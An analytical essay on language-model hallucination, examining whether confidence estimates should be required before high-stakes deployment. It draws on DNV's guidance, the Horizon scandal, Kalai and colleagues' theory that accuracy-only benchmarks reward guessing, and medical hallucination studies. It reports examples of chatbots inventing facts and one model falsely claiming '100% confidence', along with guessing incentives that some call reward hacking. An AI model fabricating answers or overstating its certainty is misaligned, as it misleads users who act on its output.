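# Hallucination and the case for measuring a language model's confidence before deployment

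## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. Much of what they write is accurate, but some of it is false, and the false statements usually read just like the true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. They matter a great deal in medicine, law and engineering, where people may act on the answers. Many safety specialists have therefore proposed that nobody should use a language model in such fields until each of its answers can come with a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right.

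Part of the difficulty comes from how a language model generates text. The model splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts them into numbers. It uses these numbers to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and thousands of others get tiny ones. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. It can take the most probable token each time, which *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes as the greedy method, or it can draw a token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often.

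These probabilities are about text. Developers obtain them by fitting the model to an enormous body of writing, so a high value means that a token is a likely continuation. Likely continuations are often true, because people have written the same true things about France many times. But the calculation contains no step that checks the fact. (Many products add a search step, which gives the model documents to work from. The answer still comes out token by token.)

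### Hallucination, confidence and abstention

A hallucination, then, is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. Some computer scientists dislike the word, since it suggests a mind that misperceives things, and prefer "fabrication" or plain "error". It has stuck anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a neat example. They asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek came up with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it did not know or asked for the context. (Why training and testing leave such answers in place is a subject of its own.)

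"Confidence" can refer to the tone of an answer, to what a model writes when a user asks how sure it is, or to a measurement. The first two are poor guides to whether the answer is correct. Shorinwa and colleagues show a model that gave a definite figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and, when the user asked, wrote that it was "100% confident". The figure failed a fact-check. The argument depends on a confidence estimate in the third sense, which is a number attached to one answer and meant as the probability that the answer is correct. Part of the research literature separates confidence, which belongs to a particular answer, from uncertainty, which belongs to the question, but much of it treats the two as opposites.

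Confidence estimates are calibrated when they match how often the predictions turn out to be correct. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates this with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other percentages she gives. Likewise, when a language model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be correct.

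A weather forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. They would lack discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to days that turn out wet than to days that turn out dry. A language model's confidence estimates can also have either property without the other, so calibration and discrimination need separate tests.

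The forecaster has to produce a forecast every day, but a language model can abstain. It can output "I don't know", or the system around it can pass the question to a person. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the common belief that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model that abstains whenever it is uncertain will not produce them. That seems right but incomplete. To abstain at the right moments, a system needs a signal that separates its unreliable answers from its reliable ones, which a confidence estimate is meant to provide.

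### DNV's version of the argument

DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships, energy installations and other industrial equipment, makes the case for measuring confidence in DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. Language models sometimes give answers that are plausible and false.
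2. Ordinary software has "deterministic logic and clear failure modes", so engineers can validate it by established methods. Those methods are inadequate for language models.
3. In high-stakes work, plausible false answers can do serious harm.
4. Therefore anyone who wants to deploy a language model in such work must first be able to quantify its confidence in its answers.

DNV illustrates the third premise with a system that reads patient records and recommends a diagnosis. The recommendation may be clinically coherent and still wrong, and a doctor who takes it as certain may overlook a condition or order unnecessary treatment. DNV's industrial example is a model that invents a scientific formula that looks credible to an engineer. *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models*, a study of 80 models, shares DNV's conclusion, and its abstract calls robust uncertainty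 estimation "essential" for safe deployment in high-stakes applications.

Premises 1 and 3 establish that some safeguard must stand between a false answer and the harm it could do, but not that the safeguard must be a confidence estimate. The argument also needs the premise, which DNV leaves unstated, that no other safeguard would be enough and that a confidence estimate would. Both parts of this premise can be challenged, and DNV itself provides some evidence against the second. It reports that calibration remains hard for open-ended writing, where there is no single correct answer, and that most methods work best on structured tasks such as multiple-choice questions. Methods that ask a model the same question several times mainly measure how consistently it answers, not whether its knowledge is reliable. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can tamper with a model's uncertainty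 measures while leaving its main answers unchanged.

DNV concludes that the methods need more work and that independent experts should validate them. DNV sells independent validation, but that doesn't make the advice wrong. A sceptic could conclude that if nobody can yet meet the condition for open-ended tasks, the argument, applied strictly, rules those tasks out.

The phrase "before deployment" is also ambiguous. Before release, a developer can measure how often a model is wrong over a set of test questions. That error rate is useful, but it is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help a doctor judge a particular recommendation. A confidence estimate for that recommendation can only be produced when the model makes it. So before release, the developer needs a method for producing these estimates and test evidence that the method works.

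### How different is ordinary software?

Premise 2 matters less to the argument than its prominence suggests, because premises 1 and 3 are just as worrying without it. It is meant to explain why language models need a new kind of safeguard when hospitals and power stations have run on software for decades without one. Whether it succeeds depends on how language models differ from ordinary software, and DNV's phrase combines several possible differences. Ordinary software may differ from a language model in having a written specification, giving the same output each time, failing visibly, or having faults that an engineer can find and repair. Some of these differences could hold without the others.

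DNV names unit testing and formal verification as the established methods that fall short. In unit testing, an engineer runs small parts of a program on inputs for which the right output is already known. In formal verification, the engineer proves mathematically that the program meets a specification. Both require the engineer to state in advance what counts as correct. This can be done for an accounting program, where each sale must change the balance once, by the right amount, but mostly can't be done for a language model. DNV gives the example of a user who asks for help with a pig that has got stuck in a pipe. To a pipeline engineer, a pig is a device that travels through the line to inspect it, while to most other people it is an animal. Another of DNV's examples is whether a certain pump is operating safely, which cannot be answered until somebody supplies the operating conditions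 and defines "safely". A great many questions do have a definite answer, and a tester who knows a person's birthday can mark a wrong date as wrong, but no tester can write out in advance the right answers to everything users will ask.

"Deterministic" most naturally means producing repeatable output, as an accounting program is expected to do. In *The model student*, researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a figure from a scientific paper, and it gave a compelling description of a figure that did not exist. When they repeated the request 24 times, nine replies again described invented figures, with differing content. In the other 15, the model either asked for a description of the figure or said it could not provide the information.

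A model can hallucinate even when little randomness is left in its output. Developers can turn most of the randomness off with a setting called temperature. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* explains that temperature controls how readily the model samples less likely responses, and that near zero the output becomes focused and predictable. But if the most probable continuation of "She was born on" is the wrong date, a model that always takes the most probable token will give the wrong date every time.

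Experiments also suggest that lowering a model's temperature does little to remove its errors. *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications* tested GPT-4o on extracting data from trial reports at nine temperatures between 0 and 2. Accuracy was 98.3% at temperature 0 and 98.2% at temperature 1, so the most repeatable setting barely reduced the errors. Those errors came from processing a supplied text, and some may not have been inventions. *MedVH* is more relevant because it tests hallucination, in models that interpret medical images. It varied GPT-4V's temperature on one task and found only minimal changes in accuracy. Newer models have since overtaken both of these, but the reasoning about the wrong date does not depend on which model is used.

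Repeatability can even make a hallucination harder to spot. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes a common form of hallucination called confabulation, in which a model that lacks the relevant knowledge gives arbitrary answers that may contradict one another from one run to the next. Somebody who had asked GPT-4 about the missing figure 25 times would have become suspicious because of the contradictions, but might well have felt reassured if it had given the same invented figure every time.

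The term "clear failure modes" reflects a hope that broken software will fail visibly, by crashing, showing an error message or producing something absurd. It often does, but the best-documented counterexample is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for the branches of the UK Post Office. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible.

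In a High Court judgment of December 2019, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so "on numerous occasions". He also found that the system had not alerted subpostmasters to such bugs, and that some had gone undiscovered for years. The technical experts on both sides agreed that any computer system has only a limited ability to warn its users of its own faults. Fraser called the original version, in use until 2010, "not remotely robust", though he accepted that the version running in 2019 was much better.

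The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) reports that hundreds of people were wrongly accused of theft and fraud, and that some went to prison. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number of wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015 at around 1,000, and reports the inquiry's finding of a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives as a result. English law had made things worse because, since 2000, the courts had presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless somebody could show otherwise. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up this rule as "the computer is always right". The presumption in effect made something very like premise 2 a rule of evidence.

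A false Horizon shortfall was dangerous for the same reasons a hallucination is. It was specific and plausible, and nothing on the screen distinguished it from a real one. Horizon is, in fairness, as much a story about an institution as about a program. Fraser's judgment records that in July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point report on one critic's allegations, and that a colleague told staff to "stand down" the same day. A fuller account of who knew what must wait for the rest of the inquiry's report. In July its chairman said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that this was still some months from ready. The managers' conduct explains why false figures went uncorrected for so long, but not why a subpostmaster had no way to recognise one.

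The contrast is much sounder when it comes to repair. Fraser (2019), in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, lists 29 entries, each with a name and the years in which it appeared, though a few did not affect branch accounts. The Callendar Square bug had effects from 2000 to 2010. A fault in the local suspense account was discovered in 2010 and is recorded as fixed that September. Some fixes introduced new faults, which are listed together as one entry. Still, each bug was a specific fault that an engineer could find and correct.

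Nobody could draw up a list of the defects that cause a language model's errors. The model produces wrong birthdays by the same calculation that produces right ones, and no faulty line of code is responsible. Developers can reduce the error rate by retraining the model, giving it documents to consult or rewarding it for abstaining, but they can't eliminate wrong birthdays by removing a single defect.

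Part of premise 2 holds, though not the part its wording stresses. Determinism is irrelevant, and ordinary software can also fail silently. But a language model has no full specification to test against and no separable faults to remove, so whoever deploys one has to expect some wrong answers for as long as it is in use, without knowing beforehand which ones. That is a good reason to check answers as they arrive instead of relying on one round of tests before release. It is not yet a reason to check them with a confidence estimate, because they can also be checked as they arrive by comparing them with a source document or having a second person read them.

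### Three readings of "precondition"

What the argument requires depends on how strictly its conclusion is read. DNV writes that reliable measurement of uncertainty is becoming a "fundamental requirement for safe deployment" in high-stakes domains. On the strictest reading, no model should be deployed for any use without a confidence estimate. Hardly anyone would apply that to a model that suggests names for a cat, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an abbreviation is less serious than a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. Even when limited to hospitals, courts and industrial plants, the strict reading is a bold claim, because a single use there that is acceptably safe without an estimate would refute it.

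A more moderate interpretation requires a confidence estimate only where people or machines act on answers that nobody has checked. It would allow two recent medical proposals whose safeguards do not depend on such an estimate. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system in which a language model writes a short narrative about a patient's readings. The software gives the model all the numbers it may use, and a filter rejects any narrative containing a number it cannot trace back to them. The designers concede that the filter limits fabrication but would still pass a narrative that misinterprets a real reading. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a review of ways to correct mistaken allergy records, requires any model-written summary that can change a record to be tied to the source record and have a clinician's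 explicit sign-off.

On the moderate reading, both designs could be acceptable, provided that somebody actually checks the answers and doesn't just have the option to. Horizon also shows the danger of relying on the option alone. The presumption that the computer was right was rebuttable, so any defendant could in principle contest the figures. In practice, a subpostmaster had little chance of proving a fault that the system did not reveal and that Fujitsu's own records did not fully capture.

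Finally, one can read "precondition" so loosely that it only means "useful". Safety engineers at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS come close to this view in *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, which lists confidence scoring alongside other measures such as vetted sources and the study of a model's internal workings. "Confidence does not equal truth", they write, and they consider wrong answers with high confidence particularly dangerous in critical settings. If they are right, the lack of a confidence estimate is not by itself a reason to hold back a system with other good safeguards, and an estimate does not justify releasing a system that lacks them.

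Few people would dispute that last claim, and most of DNV's guide needs nothing stronger. It says its methods "may help" to make AI systems safer, and it suggests sending uncertain cases to human experts, which would fit the moderate reading. The strict wording appears mainly in the summary at the top. Evidence that confidence estimates help is much easier to find than evidence that they are necessary, and a reader convinced that they help can easily conclude that they are also necessary.

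## Why training and testing leave false answers in place

If developers could remove hallucinations before release, nobody would need a confidence estimate, and DNV's condition would lapse. Developers have good commercial reasons to try, and their best models now give far fewer false answers than they used to, but some remain. The most detailed explanation of why comes from Kalai and colleagues, whose article appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. (Three of the four authors were working at OpenAI when they released a first version in 2025.)

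Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text, which produces a base model that can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions helpfully. In post-training, they adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and avoids known faults, including hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if the training text contained none, and that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

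### From checking answers to generating them

A model can give false answers because it copies errors from its training text, which contains many. Kalai and colleagues exclude this cause from their mathematical analysis by assuming that every training text is valid, so any errors the model still makes must have another cause.

The proof compares generating text with the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid. True statements and "I don't know" both count as valid. Half the texts in the test come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are picked at random from the plausible errors. Any language model can do this task because it already gives every text a probability. It accepts a text if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it.

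The central theorem connects the two tasks:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, usually far smaller than the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures miscalibration in a special sense. When both correction terms are small, a model that gets 10% of the yes-or-no test wrong must generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

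The factor of two is easiest to see for errors that the model wrongly accepts. Each possible error has a 1/(2|E|) chance of coming up in the test. The model accepts an error only if it assigns that text a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the error more than twice as often as the error comes up in the test.

The model wrongly rejects valid texts that fall below the cutoff. Because only half of the test is real writing, these texts are twice as common in real writing as in the test. A calibrated model gives all the texts below the cutoff about as much total probability as they have in real writing. Each valid text below the cutoff gets at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability must go to the errors below the cutoff.

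A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's date of birth, and the model must name one of 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors. With no data favouring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%, and δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

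The theorem is useful in practice because computer scientists already know a lot about why yes-or-no classifiers fail. These classifiers do well when the data contain a pattern, which fits OpenAI's observation that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave a bracket unclosed. They do badly when there is no pattern to learn, as with a person's date of birth, which can't be worked out from their name, job or home town.

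### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for facts such as birthdays. A base model's hallucination rate should be at least about the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many never appear. A model could memorise a fact that appears once, but the missing facts lead to false answers. The estimation method goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught yet. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in a training text, many others are probably missing from it.

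The full proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, treats the right answers to the missing questions as if they were chosen at random after training, so no training method can anticipate them. This is valid because those answers had no influence on the training text.

The rule also has correction terms, which matter for small datasets. Besides δ and a term of about half a percentage point for birthdays, it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this takes off nearly 12 points, so a single-appearance rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million, it takes off 1.5 points, and the guarantee rises to 18%. There is little room for a stronger theorem, because the paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the single-appearance rate, apart from a small term. This model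 memorises every answer in the training text and picks at random when it answers anything else.

These results hold in an idealised world where facts are independent, each can be written in only one way, and users ask about things as often as the training text discusses them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. They also report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between single appearances, calibration and hallucination. The rule is hard to apply to a commercial model, though. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of the same theory, points out that both the probability of unseen facts and the miscalibration have to be estimated indirectly, and that estimating the first requires access to the training text.

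The rule explains only some hallucinations. It gives no useful bound for country capitals, which appear constantly in the training text and which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain why models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which tend to appear in many places too. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent these references because a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database of titles would.

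Better models can fix some errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word. The OpenAI preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each of the ten times it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But reasoning can't recover a person's birthday if the training data doesn't contain it.

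### Why a calibrated model makes things up

The theorem's bound matters only when δ is small, so a calibrated model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence, absurd as it sounds, and write that models should be poorly calibrated after post-training. Yet advocates of confidence estimates treat calibration as a protection against hallucination.

There is no contradiction, because the theorem and confidence estimates involve different numbers. The theorem is about the calibration of the probabilities that a base model gives to whole texts. δ compares the total probability the model gives to all the texts above the cutoff with the share of real writing those texts make up. A confidence estimate is about whether one particular answer is correct.

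In the birthday example, a probability of 1/365 for each date is a fair statement of the odds. The hallucination arises because the software then draws one date and prints it as a fact. If it printed "1/365" next to the date, that confidence estimate would be calibrated too, and any sensible person would ignore the date. (The result would make odd prose. OpenAI's preprint imagines a chatbot that writes "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th.")

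Now suppose developers train the model to answer "I don't know" whenever somebody asks for this woman's birthday. It makes no errors, but it abstains where people who write about her would give a date, so δ is large and the model is now badly calibrated by the theorem's measure. Its confidence estimates for the answers it does give could still be perfectly calibrated.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because its standard measure, cross-entropy, gives a model a worse score the less probability it assigned to the text that people actually wrote. If the model gave too little total probability to the texts above the cutoff, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the score, and training tends to make such improvements. Post-training uses other objectives, so it can make a model abstain.

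Calibrating a model's reported confidence doesn't prevent hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly, report 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. Whether the wrong answers harmed anyone would depend on how the user, or the software around the model, responded to the reported confidence.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle remove most hallucinations by teaching a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that this hasn't happened because of how developers score models. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and leaderboards publish the results. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises a model's average score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.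 A guess with a 10% chance, for example, adds a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining adds nothing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 points, and "I don't know" would probably count as one. A fair reply that contains hallucinations should get 5 or 6. OpenAI's published rules for its models, by contrast, rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

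Ranking models by accuracy can favor the one that gives more false answers. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. With an added instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, with 21.8% against 20.2%.

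GPT-5-mini's results also show that it usually abstained when it would have answered wrongly. When it answered about another 62% of the questions, its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56. If its other answers stayed much the same, roughly nine out of ten abstentions had prevented a false answer.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) presents SimpleQA, a benchmark that grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those on which it isn't confident. Companies often report the plain accuracy figure anyway, which is why OpenAI argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty won't be enough and that the main benchmarks need new scoring.

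Guessing raises a model's expected score when a benchmark measures only accuracy, but how much of today's hallucination this causes is less certain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but do not separate them experimentally. Benchmarks may also not be the only incentive to guess. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. If customers share this preference, a company that fixed its benchmarks would still be tempted to release a model that always answers.

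### Stating the penalty in the question

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). So answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence if the penalty is 1, above 75% if it is 3 and above 90% if it is 9. (The OpenAI preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a misprint.) The right penalty for a real use depends on how much harm an error would do.

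Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Without it, a model cannot adjust its answers to the penalty and may score badly for being too cautious or too bold under a rule it was not given.

To see which kind of scoring would encourage developers to reduce hallucination, the authors tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. (Agreement between repeated answers is also one way to estimate confidence.)

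The table gives each model's average score without and with the check. In the "unstated" columns, the model received only the question, and in the "stated" columns, it also received the scoring rule.

| Model | No penalty, unstated | Penalty 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
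| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column of scores shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for all four models. The share of wrong answers, found by subtracting the second column from the first, fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of these models' false answers. When the scoring rule was stated, the check improved every score.

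The experiment gives clearer evidence for using penalties than for stating them. The check also raised every score in the second column, where the models were not warned of a penalty. Stating the penalty did help GPT-5, whose score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The gains in the "no penalty, stated" column come from a different procedure, in which the instructions forbade abstaining and each model instead chose the better of its two answers. These small gains show that a second look helps, not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

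The results at higher penalties are the most relevant to high-stakes work. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always output "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers the model gave were correct, even though its instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, so instructing them to answer only when they were sure did not, on its own, make their answers reliable.

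Newer models do much better on tests that penalise errors. The benchmark company Artificial Analysis runs one with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a scale from −100 to 100. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero at its launch, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 13. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current, harder version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and gives no definite answer to about 9%, so when it lacks the right answer it still gives a wrong one more often than not.

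Other current models abstain much more readily. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, and two versions of Gemini 4 have a rate of 4%. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, because a model can get one by abstaining from nearly every question. The small LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%.

Larger models and longer reasoning have also reduced hallucination, but only partly. On a different benchmark, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported hallucination rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, all since superseded. A search engine gives models many of the facts they lack, but as the OpenAI preprint notes, accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

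### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli claim in *Hallucination is inevitable* (2024) that removing hallucinations is mathematically impossible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument. It starts with a numbered list of all possible language models and another of all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than what model 1 outputs, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 outputs, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question.

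The argument is valid, but its "correct answers" are chosen only to contradict the models. It also counts "I don't know" as an error, because that isn't the answer the definition assigns. Mohsin and colleagues give a less artificial example, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, and people ask chatbots whether a piece of code will finish. But the theorem that Mohsin and colleagues derive from the halting problem covers only models that must answer yes or no.

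Kalai and colleagues reply in the OpenAI preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is accurate, this system never hallucinates.

The reply succeeds against the claim as stated, but the system it describes can answer almost nothing. Imamura works out a case in which some loss of answers is unavoidable. In a formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. Imamura uses a classical result in logic to show that no program can answer "yes" to every statement with a proof, answer "no" to every statement with a disproof, and abstain on the rest. A program that never answers wrongly must therefore also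 abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof.

That limit doesn't apply everywhere. As Imamura notes, there is a method for deciding whether any statement in arithmetic with addition alone is true, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often real systems go wrong. Few questions in a hospital resemble the halting problem. The practical dispute is about how many useful answers a system must give up to keep false ones acceptably rare.

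Developers can remove hallucinations before deployment when a system only has to answer a short, fixed list of questions, a case DNV's argument overlooks. The database in Kalai and colleagues' example needs no confidence estimate, because a question either matches an entry or doesn't. A model that answers open questions has no such list, so it needs another way to tell when to abstain.

### What error-free testing can prove

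A hospital might settle for less than perfection and ask only for proof that errors are very rare. Testing can provide this, but it takes a lot of questions. If a system gives wrong answers at a rate p, and the test questions are independent, the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, a tester needs n to be large enough that a system with error rate p would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect run. That gives

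n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an error rate of 1 in 100, the tester needs 299 questions without an error. For 1 in 1,000 it takes 2,995, and for 1 in 10,000 it takes 29,956. A handy approximation is three divided by the error rate. Even a perfect score on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions would only show an error rate below about 1 in 1,440.

These figures assume that the system makes no errors in the test. A single error raises the requirement for 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 questions to about 4,740. To have a good chance of passing, a system must be far better than the standard it has to meet. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still make at least one error in about a quarter of 2,995-question tests. A person marking 29,956 answers at five minutes each would need nearly 2,500 hours.

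The calculation also assumes that the marking is correct, that the test questions resemble those in actual use, and that nobody changes the system afterwards. Good results on textbook questions give little assurance that a model can handle a doctor's muddled notes, and a new version of the model needs a new test.

A test's error rate is an average, however many questions the test contains, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect errors to cluster on topics that the training text covers thinly. Suppose 99% of the questions put to a medical system concern common conditions, on which it is never wrong, and 1% concern rare ones, on which it is wrong one time in ten. Its overall error rate is 1 in 1,000, but a doctor who asks about a rare condition faces a risk a hundred times higher, and she can't tell this from the published figure. Testers could report rare conditions separately, but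 one in ten would still be an average over many patients. A confidence estimate is meant to show how likely the system is to be wrong on the particular question she asks.

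## Deciding whether a use needs a confidence estimate, and how high to set the bar

A doctor who knew that one recommendation was 90% likely to be right and another 99.9% would still have to decide which to check. The decision depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a wrong answer would do. A hospital can time the checks, but the harm is much harder to measure, because most published evidence about hallucination counts errors, and an error does harm only when somebody acts on it.

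### Medical errors and the missing evidence of harm

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven tasks and measured the share of answers that were free of hallucination. The median was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models trained specially for medicine. The tests involved no patients, and some had little to do with clinical care. Med-HALT, the benchmark they used, includes four tasks in which a model must match a medical paper's title or abstract to its web address or catalogue number. A model that fails these tasks is inventing references, which is bad but does not result in a patient getting the wrong drug.

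Figures like these tend to lose their qualifications when other people repeat them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* that frontier models hallucinate in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks. This figure almost certainly comes from the median score of 76.6% in Kim and colleagues' study, since the two add up to exactly 100%. The best model in that study did far better, scoring 97.9% according to Heydari and Alavi (2026) in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*.

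Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by having seven medically trained annotators read models' answers about 20 published hospital cases and grade each error from no risk to catastrophic. When asked to put the events of an illness in order, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 24.6% and o1 a rate of 0.25%, though newer models have replaced both. The annotators often disagreed about how dangerous an error was, scoring 0.347 on an index where 1 means complete agreement. In one case GPT-4o left out a gastric bypass, a stomach operation that was very important to the diagnosis. One annotator marked the omission, while two others objected only to the timing of events.

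The same researchers surveyed people who work in medicine and received 70 complete responses. They report that 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and that 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The second figure looks weaker in the detailed results. The survey asked people to rate the impact of hallucinations from 1 (none) to 5 (very high), and 50 of the 59 who answered (84.7%) chose 2 or more. If the reported 84.7% comes from this question, it includes 22 people who rated the impact as low. Only seven chose 4 or 5. Only 23 of the 75 people who took part were physicians, and 29 were medical researchers.

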